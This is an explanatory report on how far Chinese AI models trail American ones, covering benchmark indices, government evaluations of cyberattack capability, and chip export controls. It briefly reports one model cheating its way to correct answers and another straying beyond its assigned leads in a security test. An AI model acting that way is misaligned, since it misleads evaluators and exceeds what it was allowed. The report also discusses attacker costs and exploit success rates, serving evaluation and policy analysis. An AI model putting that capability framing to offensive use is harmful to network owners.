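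Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the changes. Version 5 dropped four tests, replaced a physics test with a harder edition and added three tests that together make up 40% of the score. Multiplying the difference between the two models on each added test by the test's weight shows how much it contributes to the 12-point gap:

| Added test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
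|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 45.5% | 25.5% | 3.0 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 58.7% | 34% | 3.7 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |

The added tests therefore account for nearly ten of the 12 points. Kimi's scores and Opus 5.5's HLE-Diamond score come from ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). Opus 5.5's other two scores come from a comparison in Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* and may differ by a few points from what Artificial Analysis measured. The two articles give different scores for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, 68% and 63%.

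According to ITHome, version 5 removed the inflation in scores that companies had gained by optimising for public questions. Tests with private questions or hidden answers now make up 60% of the index. But Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, which contribute almost seven of the ten points, are not private. A simpler explanation is that the new tests are harder and so separate strong models better. Leaks may still have helped Kimi on the old version, since developers have had less time to train on the new public tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro did have the highest score of any model, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test that Artificial Analysis kept from version 4.3.

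FrontierCode 2.0 is an example of a harder test. A model has to change the code of a real open-source project well enough for the project's maintainers to accept the result, and failing a single essential check means a score of zero. An October update of V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, did fairly well, scoring 28% against 25.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But it had 32 points on the whole index, 26 fewer than Opus 5.5. Earlier that month, Bloomberg Intelligence had put V4.1 Flash within 3% of Anthropic's best model.

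Index scores from different versions can't be compared directly. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, while its much-improved successor, Fable 5.2, scored 65 in November. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index, partly modelled on Epoch AI's ECI, for comparisons over time. The gap grew from three points to 18 mostly because version 5 revealed a difference that already existed, not because Chinese developers lost several months of ground in a single month.

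### Doubts about CAISI's tests

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which also administers the export controls on chips. A finding that Chinese models lag well behind suits a government that wants to show its policy works and that customers should buy American. But CAISI also publishes results that favour Chinese developers. It found V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on most tests, and it estimated a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 than for V4 Pro.

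Outsiders also cannot check PortBench, one of the tests on which Chinese models do worst. They have to trust that its tasks are sensible and that CAISI graded them fairly. Any private test has this problem, but publishing the tasks would let developers train on them. CAISI has promised a detailed description, which would help somewhat.

CAISI fixed its set of tests in advance, so it could not drop tests on which V4 Pro did well, but it could still have chosen kinds of test on which earlier Chinese models were known to be weak. It reproduced some of the developers' own scores for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, so it probably ran both models correctly, but that is not evidence that PortBench is a good test.

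Tests that CAISI doesn't control provide better support for the lag. V4 Pro scored 17 points below Opus 4.6 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which the ARC Prize Foundation created. Artificial Analysis, a private company with its own tests, also found a wide gap after it made its index harder. Neither result confirms CAISI's figure of eight months, but both make it unlikely that CAISI's private tests alone produced the lag.

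The criticism of CAISI's cost comparison is stronger. CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro or cost significantly more per token (the small unit of text by which developers charge), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than that model on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The filter removed the leading American models, against which V4 Pro's price advantage is greatest. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points higher than V4 Pro on a set of business tasks but cost $3.48 per task, compared with $0.03. The comparison with GPT-5.4 mini does little to explain why a customer might choose a Chinese model, but it doesn't affect the estimated lag, because CAISI calculates that from test results alone.

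### What users notice

Lambert thinks Chinese models do keep pace in practice. Weeks after GLM-5.2 came out, AI researchers told him they were still using it because it was fast and simple to work with. He considers the scores Z.ai published for GLM-5.3 genuine, though he wrote this before he could test the weights extensively. But he expects GLM-5.3 to be good at a narrower range of tasks than the leading Claude and GPT models, and it cannot process images.

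Lambert attributes the close race mainly to release dates. He estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Customers therefore compare a new Chinese model with an older American one. He thinks the American companies very likely have far better models internally, so Chinese developers could keep pace in the market while lagging considerably in what they can build.

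Other industry observers agree that the latest Chinese models are useful for serious work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast, but write that nobody used DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work. Yet in February 2025 R1 was only five points behind the leading American model on Arena, much closer than the best Chinese model was a year later, so Arena's votes were evidently a poor guide even to usefulness at work.

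Everyday requests reveal little difference between models, because several handle them well. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi finds Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, despite its seven-point lead on the index. The difference appears in difficult, complex or long tasks. Settings can matter more than the choice of model. According to ITHome, Opus 5.5 gains 23 points between its lowest and highest effort levels, at ten times the cost per task. At the lowest level it would score about 35, below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46.

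Arena and LiveBench can therefore support the claim that Chinese models are good enough for many ordinary purposes, but not the claim that China has reached the frontier. The second claim requires evidence from tests that the best models still often fail, run by someone other than the developers and preferably using questions the models have not seen. CAISI's suite and version 5 of the Intelligence Index come closer to this standard, and both show a clear American lead.

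Rankings based on easier tasks still matter for misuse. Near parity on Arena suggests that Chinese models are already good enough to draft propaganda or summarise intercepted messages. A long attack on a well-defended network is more like the tasks on which the gap remains wide.

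## The gap in cyberattack capability

Outsiders have measured AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks better than any other dangerous ability, largely because a computer can check the result. An exploit, which is a program that uses a flaw in other software to attack it, either takes over its target or fails. Testers can also run a complete break-in on a simulated network without harming anyone, and estimate how long the same job would take a human expert.

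A model's ability to help make biological or chemical weapons is harder to test than its ability to hack. Checking whether its instructions for making a dangerous agent work would require a laboratory experiment that is itself dangerous. There seems to be no public measurement of the gap between American and Chinese models in these fields comparable to those for hacking. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and recorded how often it answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were right. The lags below apply only to hacking, and extending them to biological or chemical weapons would be a guess.

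### Four to seven months behind

The AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, has tested frontier models on hacking since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July 2026, gives its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the leading open-weight models, on two kinds of exercise.

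The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. A technical person who knows little about security can do 18 of them, while eight normally require someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

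The second exercise used a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model carries out an attack from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier in hacking.

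AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, but both figures come from GLM-5.2. V4 Pro did worse on the cyber range than a seven-month-old model that was already behind the leaders of its day, so its lag there must have been longer than seven months. AISI gives cyber ranges less weight than the narrow tasks because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long job. State hackers working alongside a model could make up for either weakness, so a model that stalls when left alone may still be useful to them.

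The gap had narrowed. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. CAISI independently judged GLM-5.2 to be as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, compared with about six months for its overall ability. Hacking was therefore not a particular weakness of the best Chinese open-weight model in June 2026.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although repetition helps only with tasks that a model sometimes completes. AISI also compared costs on the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

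| Pair of models | Closed model, per task | Open-weight model, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the cost to a real attacker could differ.

The lag gives defenders time to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears and before it becomes available without safeguards. AISI warns against assuming that the next lag will be as short as the last. Every closed model that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had recorded, so its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

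### Kimi K3 and the hardest steps

The jump is clearest on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, a model earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any program on the target, which amounts to full control. In early July 2026, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21%, GPT-5.5 at 41% and Mythos Preview at 57%.

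Ho points out in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that near-maximum scores on older tests had partly hidden Mythos Preview's big advance in developing exploits.

Later in July, CAISI (2026) published a test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that it ran jointly with AISI. The table gives the results. The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

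| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 clearly outperformed GLM-5.2, but both models earned credit for the early stages of an exploit without ever completing one. A human expert might be able to finish an exploit that Kimi K3 had started, but an unskilled attacker would have nothing usable.

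Kimi K3 completed the cyber range The Last Ones in one of ten runs, and the other nine reached about step 15 on average. CAISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the range, the best two in six and seven of ten runs. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. At six in ten, three attempts are enough. In a simulation, the extra attempts cost only money, but on a real network each failure could alert the defenders. With only ten runs, one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to more than 40%, so the average step reached is the more reliable comparison.

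The joint test's cap of 100 million tokens may have stopped some runs that would have gone further, and a government could afford to continue them. The test range is also easier than a real target because it has no active defenders or defensive tools, models are not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route through the network. CAISI also combines results into a single cyber score for each model, using much the same method as for its estimate of the overall lag. Kimi K3's score is based only on ExploitBench, which covers flaws in just one piece of software, because the way the model was hosted restricted the choice of tests. The other models' scores draw on more tests and are more certain.

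The institutes also tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most that each model could do. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the practical difference for an attacker choosing between Kimi K3 and an ordinary account with an American company is smaller than the table suggests.

### Tests in which Chinese models did better

In November 2026, two Chinese models came first and second in a test by A Security, an Israeli company that sells AI-based security tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company compared them with five American models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, but tested no Anthropic model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once across three runs.

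A Security generated new web applications for the test, so no model could have trained on them, and gave them realistic defences. But each set of applications contained only 14 flaws, so 93% means 13 of them and 86% means 12. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came third, also found 86%, one flaw fewer than the winner. The models worked inside A Security's own system of four agents, which gave each of them the same 100 leads to follow up. The test therefore measures how well a model investigates leads it is given, which is a much shorter task than planning an attack on a network.

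DeepSeek's advantage in cost was far larger. V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 for the cheapest American model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 cost slightly more than Gemini, at $10.49. These figures exclude the cost of finding the leads. V4.1 Flash also strayed from its assigned leads more often than the others, which would worry a company testing its own systems but would hardly matter to an attacker.

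*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a report by the security company Irregular, covers three sets of tests. Kimi K3 did well on short technical tasks. On CyScenarioBench, which consists of attacks in several stages, it became the first open-weight model to complete a scenario in Irregular's testing, where GLM-5.2 had completed none. In the hardest set, open-ended research on real software, Kimi K3 made progress but had no confirmed success.

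At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could complete a single CyScenarioBench scenario. Closed models first did so in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did the same in the summer, which fits a lag of around half a year. But one completed scenario is a low bar, and Irregular still gives the best closed models "a clear advantage" in long operations, though it names no particular American model in the comparison. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, which Irregular tested later, completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but the company cautioned that memorised code may have contributed.

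Kimi K3 was also the strongest model in *Watching Agents Work*, a comparison on 54 targets by the security vendor ProjectDiscovery. The only closed models in the comparison were Anthropic's, and the most advanced of them was Claude Opus 4.8, a public model that scored well below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Running Kimi K3 against all 54 targets cost $24.09.

The software around a model can matter more than the model. Hacktron's *open weight models vs frontier models*, another vendor's test, scores GPT-5.5 at 89% in Hacktron's own system, ahead of DeepSeek V4 at 69% and GLM-5.2 at 60%. When GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, its score dropped to 49%, below both Chinese models. A state with good engineers could therefore offset part of a model's lag by building better software around it. A vendor's ranking may also change when the models run outside that vendor's product.

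### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 provides a fixed date for testing the lag. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier frontier models, and it was the first to complete The Last Ones. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version did better in May. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

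Kimi K3 did not match Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and Mythos Preview 57%. These figures come from separate reports, but the two reports' scores for GLM-5.2 differ by only three points, which suggests that the results are roughly comparable. Kimi K3 first completed The Last Ones a little over three months after Mythos Preview was announced, but it did so much less reliably than Mythos Preview.

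GLM-5.3 came much closer. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, by having it practise security tasks in controlled environments. By Z.ai's own figures, it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both on ExploitBench.

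Six weeks later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work at Anthropic, which had tested both models. The table lists the company's figures, as reported in Ahmed (2026), *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, alongside the earlier government results.

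| Test | Mythos Preview | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, government tests | 57% | Kimi K3: 32% |
| ExploitBench, Anthropic's test | 56 out of 410 | GLM-5.3: 50 out of 410 |
| Anthropic's internal test | 6% | GLM-5.3: 4%; Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 0% |
| The Last Ones, complete runs | 6 out of 10 (May version) | Kimi K3: 1 out of 10 |

The second row comes closest to a match. The total of 410 probably represents ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws, and a difference of six could easily be due to chance. The two ExploitBench rows can't be combined because the government score includes partial progress and Anthropic's apparently does not.

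DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero on Anthropic's internal test but came first two months later in A Security's test, which measured how well models follow up leads on web applications. Skill at that task is evidently a poor predictor of the abilities that made Mythos Preview exceptional, so A Security's ranking can't show whether an open-weight model has caught up with Mythos Preview.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and a finding that a rival has given everyone a powerful hacking tool supports its case for restricting such models. But Anthropic is also conceding that a Chinese company has nearly caught up with a model it considered too dangerous to release generally. Fasano and colleagues also cite CAISI's assessment of 17 September, which ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. That partly supports Anthropic's claim, though a model can lead the open-weight field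 and still fall short of Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines several tests, is less favourable to GLM-5.3. Barry puts the lag at six to seven months. Counted back from the model's release in August, that gives January or February 2026, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Counted back from October, it gives March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. The index can be reconciled with the more favourable results if GLM-5.3 caught up in developing exploits but remained further behind in other kinds of hacking.

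Anthropic's evidence suggests that by early December 2026, one open-weight model had come close to Mythos Preview at developing exploits. Z.ai announced the model just over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and released the weights a little under five months after. scaling01's forecasts for catching up in general ability were much later, around the end of December for Z.ai and March 2027 for Chinese models as a whole. A developer that trains its model to hack may catch up in that one dangerous skill well before it catches up in general ability.

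The lag appears to be longer for long attacks on a network. Kimi K3 completed one run, far short of Mythos Preview's six out of ten, and an open-weight model would also need some success on Cooling Tower to match Mythos Preview. AISI reported Mythos Preview's results on both ranges in mid-May, so if no open-weight model has matched them, the lag on this kind of task has already reached nearly seven months. Running GLM-5.3 on both ranges under AISI's conditions would be the most informative test, because it would show whether the model's skill with exploits carries over to an operation lasting many hours.

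The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may be weak in this area because Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's answers, from which Anthropic's filters remove advanced hacking. This is conjecture, but it partly fits the progress of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had practise security tasks directly. Filters on an American service cannot prevent such training, which affects how quickly gaps like this can close.

### The closed frontier in December

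American models have surpassed Mythos Preview's results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder cyber range with stronger security and no planted route through it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

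Zero Energy is still easier to attack than a well-guarded company. It had automated protection but no security team monitoring it, one important Windows defence was off, and a network configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The models' safeguards were also disabled. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

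AISI has so far described results on this range only for OpenAI's models, so it is unknown how a Chinese model would do. GLM-5.3 would probably fail, since it trailed GPT-5.6 Sol at developing exploits even by Z.ai's own figures. If an open-weight model takes as long to match GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as GLM-5.3 took to approach Mythos Preview, anyone will be able to download a model that capable in late January 2027. That estimate is based on one precedent in one skill, and taking over a hardened network requires more than writing exploits, so the wait could well be longer.

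## Computing power, export controls and how long the lead can last

How soon an open-weight model matches GPT-6 Astra depends partly on how much computing power Chinese developers can get. The United States has restricted their supply of chips since 2022, and in November 2026 it moved to restrict the chips they rent abroad.

### How chips become capability

Developers use computing power for pre-training, post-training, experiments and serving users. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Post-training then teaches it to do useful work, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, software grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Hard tasks require many long attempts, which uses a lot of computing power. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers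 the chip industry, estimates that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and projects 55% for late 2026, Qian reports. It projects that pre-training's share will fall from 67% to 7% over the same period.

Researchers also need chips to test ideas in small training runs before they commit to a large one. Qian writes that shortages leave researchers at Chinese companies less free to do this. Serving users takes up chips that could be used for research, but it also brings in revenue to buy more.

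Even a large advantage in computing power gives a lead of only months. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, but that Chinese models are about 6.5 months behind, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. IFP calculates that a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months and that Chinese developers close roughly half of that gap through distillation, Heffernan reports in *United States vs China* (2026).

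Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of computing power, so each doubling adds about the same amount. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for a little over three months of the 13-month lead that IFP estimates. If that pattern holds, increasing the American advantage from 16-fold to 32-fold would lengthen the lead by only about three months.

### The size of the gap

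ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and Epoch AI both compare different chips using H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of an H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had around 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power in May 2026.

China's share of computing power is hard to measure because smugglers bring in some chips and Chinese companies rent others abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* excludes smuggled chips, while its *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate where chips ended up. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, made separate estimates from supply and demand, and IFP also counts rented capacity.

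| Estimate | What it counts | China's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips that Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled ones | Just over 5% of the world total |
| Epoch AI, since 2022 | Chips that ended up in China, including Chinese-made ones | About 10% of the world total |
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | Chips in China, including smuggled ones | 2.5–2.8 million H100-equivalents |
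| IFP, 2026 | Chips in China and capacity rented abroad | 4.6 million H100-equivalents |

Rented chips make up about one million of IFP's total of 4.6 million, or about a fifth. For 2027, IFP expects 2.8 million of 8.8 million to be rented, or about a third. A rule against renting therefore affects a large part of the computing power that Chinese companies were counting on.

About 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States. The American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. The gap between individual data centres is even wider. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

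American companies also invest far more. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five largest American cloud and internet companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for their main Chinese counterparts. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so they have far less revenue to spend on chips.

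### Huawei and the memory shortage

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the company's position in 2026. A petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their total computing power | 880,000 H100-equivalents | 23 million H100-equivalents |
| Peak speed of a leading chip (4-bit numbers) | 2 petaFLOPS (Ascend 950) | 13.5 petaFLOPS (B300) |
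| Memory bandwidth of a leading chip | 4 TB/s (Ascend 950DT) | 8 TB/s (B300) |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip has six to seven times the computing power, so the total computing power it produces is about 26 times Huawei's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's margins of error, Huawei's total is at most 6% of Nvidia's.

Export controls limit the quality and number of Huawei's chips. SMIC, which makes them, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. The think tank CNAS estimates that 26% of the chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*.

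High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is an even tighter limit. It consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. The United States added HBM to its controls in December 2024, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. By then Chinese companies had stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks, which Epoch AI expects them to use up in 2026. Of this year's 1.5 million Ascend chips, only about 240,000 contain Chinese HBM, half use slower memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

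Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a nearly 200-fold advantage overall. By 2028 Chinese memory makers have narrowed the HBM gap to 11 times, but Huawei's processors have fallen further behind, so Nvidia gets nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte and is still about 100 times ahead overall. Even if Chinese memory production grew 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei would make only 12–18 million H100-equivalents that year, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia in 2028.

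Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that China can make up for weaker chips by connecting four or ten times as many, since it has plenty of energy. Nvidia benefits if Washington believes this, because the argument weakens the case for restricting the company's sales. Huawei does build very large systems, including one planned for late 2026 that links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. But this approach needs far more AI chips than China can make. Huang also claimed that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that such chips run cars and washing machines and are useless for training a frontier model.

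Ascend chips are more competitive for serving users than for training. Generating an answer depends heavily on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes the 950DT costs about $20,000, and at that price it offers as much bandwidth per dollar as a B300. The chip shortage is therefore a bigger obstacle to developing a new frontier model than to running an existing one.

### Export controls and the ways around them

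The rules of October 2022 and October 2023 restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to manufacture them, according to BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Nvidia responded by designing chips that stayed just within the limits. DeepSeek used one of these, the H800, for its V3 and R1 models, as Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The US government later required export licences for another, the H20, which left Nvidia with billions of dollars of unsold stock.

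In January 2026 the United States began considering applications to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. ServerNews reports that American exporters must show that the sales do not disadvantage American customers, and that Chinese buyers must submit the chips for independent testing in the United States. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Sales have so far been nowhere near that level, and a US official called them "minimal" in July 2026. China has also limited demand by telling new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips, according to a Reuters report that Heffernan cites.

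Smuggling has brought in far more. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered China illegally through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Trade statistics suggest that one route runs through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

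Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries, which was generally legal. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia told data centre operators in November 2026 that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. Chinese customers could still have used almost half of a data centre under that condition.

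### The rental rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, BIS released a much stricter rule. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced American chips to a data centre if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). KIberblick puts the limit at about 750 H100s or 330 newer B200s. The rule also covers intermediaries that train models for Chinese companies. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the data centre's customers are, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States.

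A rough calculation shows how little a developer can train with 750 H100s. Each performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training, and developers typically achieve around 40% of that. Together, the chips would manage about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. By Epoch AI's estimate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the time needed would be

9.7 × 10²⁴ / (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds,

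or about a year. GPT-5 would take about seven years. Training at lower precision would be faster, but neither figure includes the experiments that come before a final run.

The rule has gaps, however. It requires licences for shipments, so it does not directly stop a data centre from renting out chips it already has, although a data centre with a large Chinese customer would struggle to get more. The limit also applies separately to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a company could rent 700 H100s at each of several unlinked sites. This would be impractical for one large training run, because the chips must constantly exchange data, but good enough for experiments and for serving users.

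Reuters reported on 26 November that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. The new rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to Head Topics' *US Chip Curbs and Distillation Crackdown Slow Chinese AI Models*, which relays the report. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power, which would put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has also dropped a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*.

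These accounts come from unnamed insiders, and Moonshot's forecast is for the worst case. The rule is unlikely to be the main reason Z.ai missed its November date, since it had been in force for only a week. The insiders attributed that delay partly to American companies' improved defences against distillation. It is therefore too early to say how much the rule has slowed Chinese developers.

The export controls may not last. China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and threatened countermeasures, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The threat is serious because the United States depends on critical minerals from China. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) observes that this dependence has already made Washington reluctant to retaliate in trade disputes.

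### Talent, electricity and data

Qian argues that neither China's researchers, its electricity nor its data will make up for its shortage of chips in the near term, though many people expect them to close the gap.

The argument from talent rests on China's many science graduates and on researchers who have returned from the United States, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. Qian counters that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth of American salaries, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. These figures show that few researchers leave the United States, but not how many graduates now stay in China instead of going abroad. DeepSeek's small staff could also reflect how good its researchers are. JPMorganChase counts AI engineers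 among China's main strengths, and Qian's figures do not refute that. Her stronger point is that good researchers make slower progress when they lack the chips to test their ideas.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Heffernan argues that energy will decide the contest, because China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, and American data centres could be 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. Qian's answer to such arguments is that electricity cannot substitute for missing chips. On Heffernan's own estimates, the Huawei chips made since 2025 will be able to use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026, which supports Qian for now. Qian also notes that China produces less electricity per person, but this matters little because a country does not need to build data centres in proportion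 to its population.

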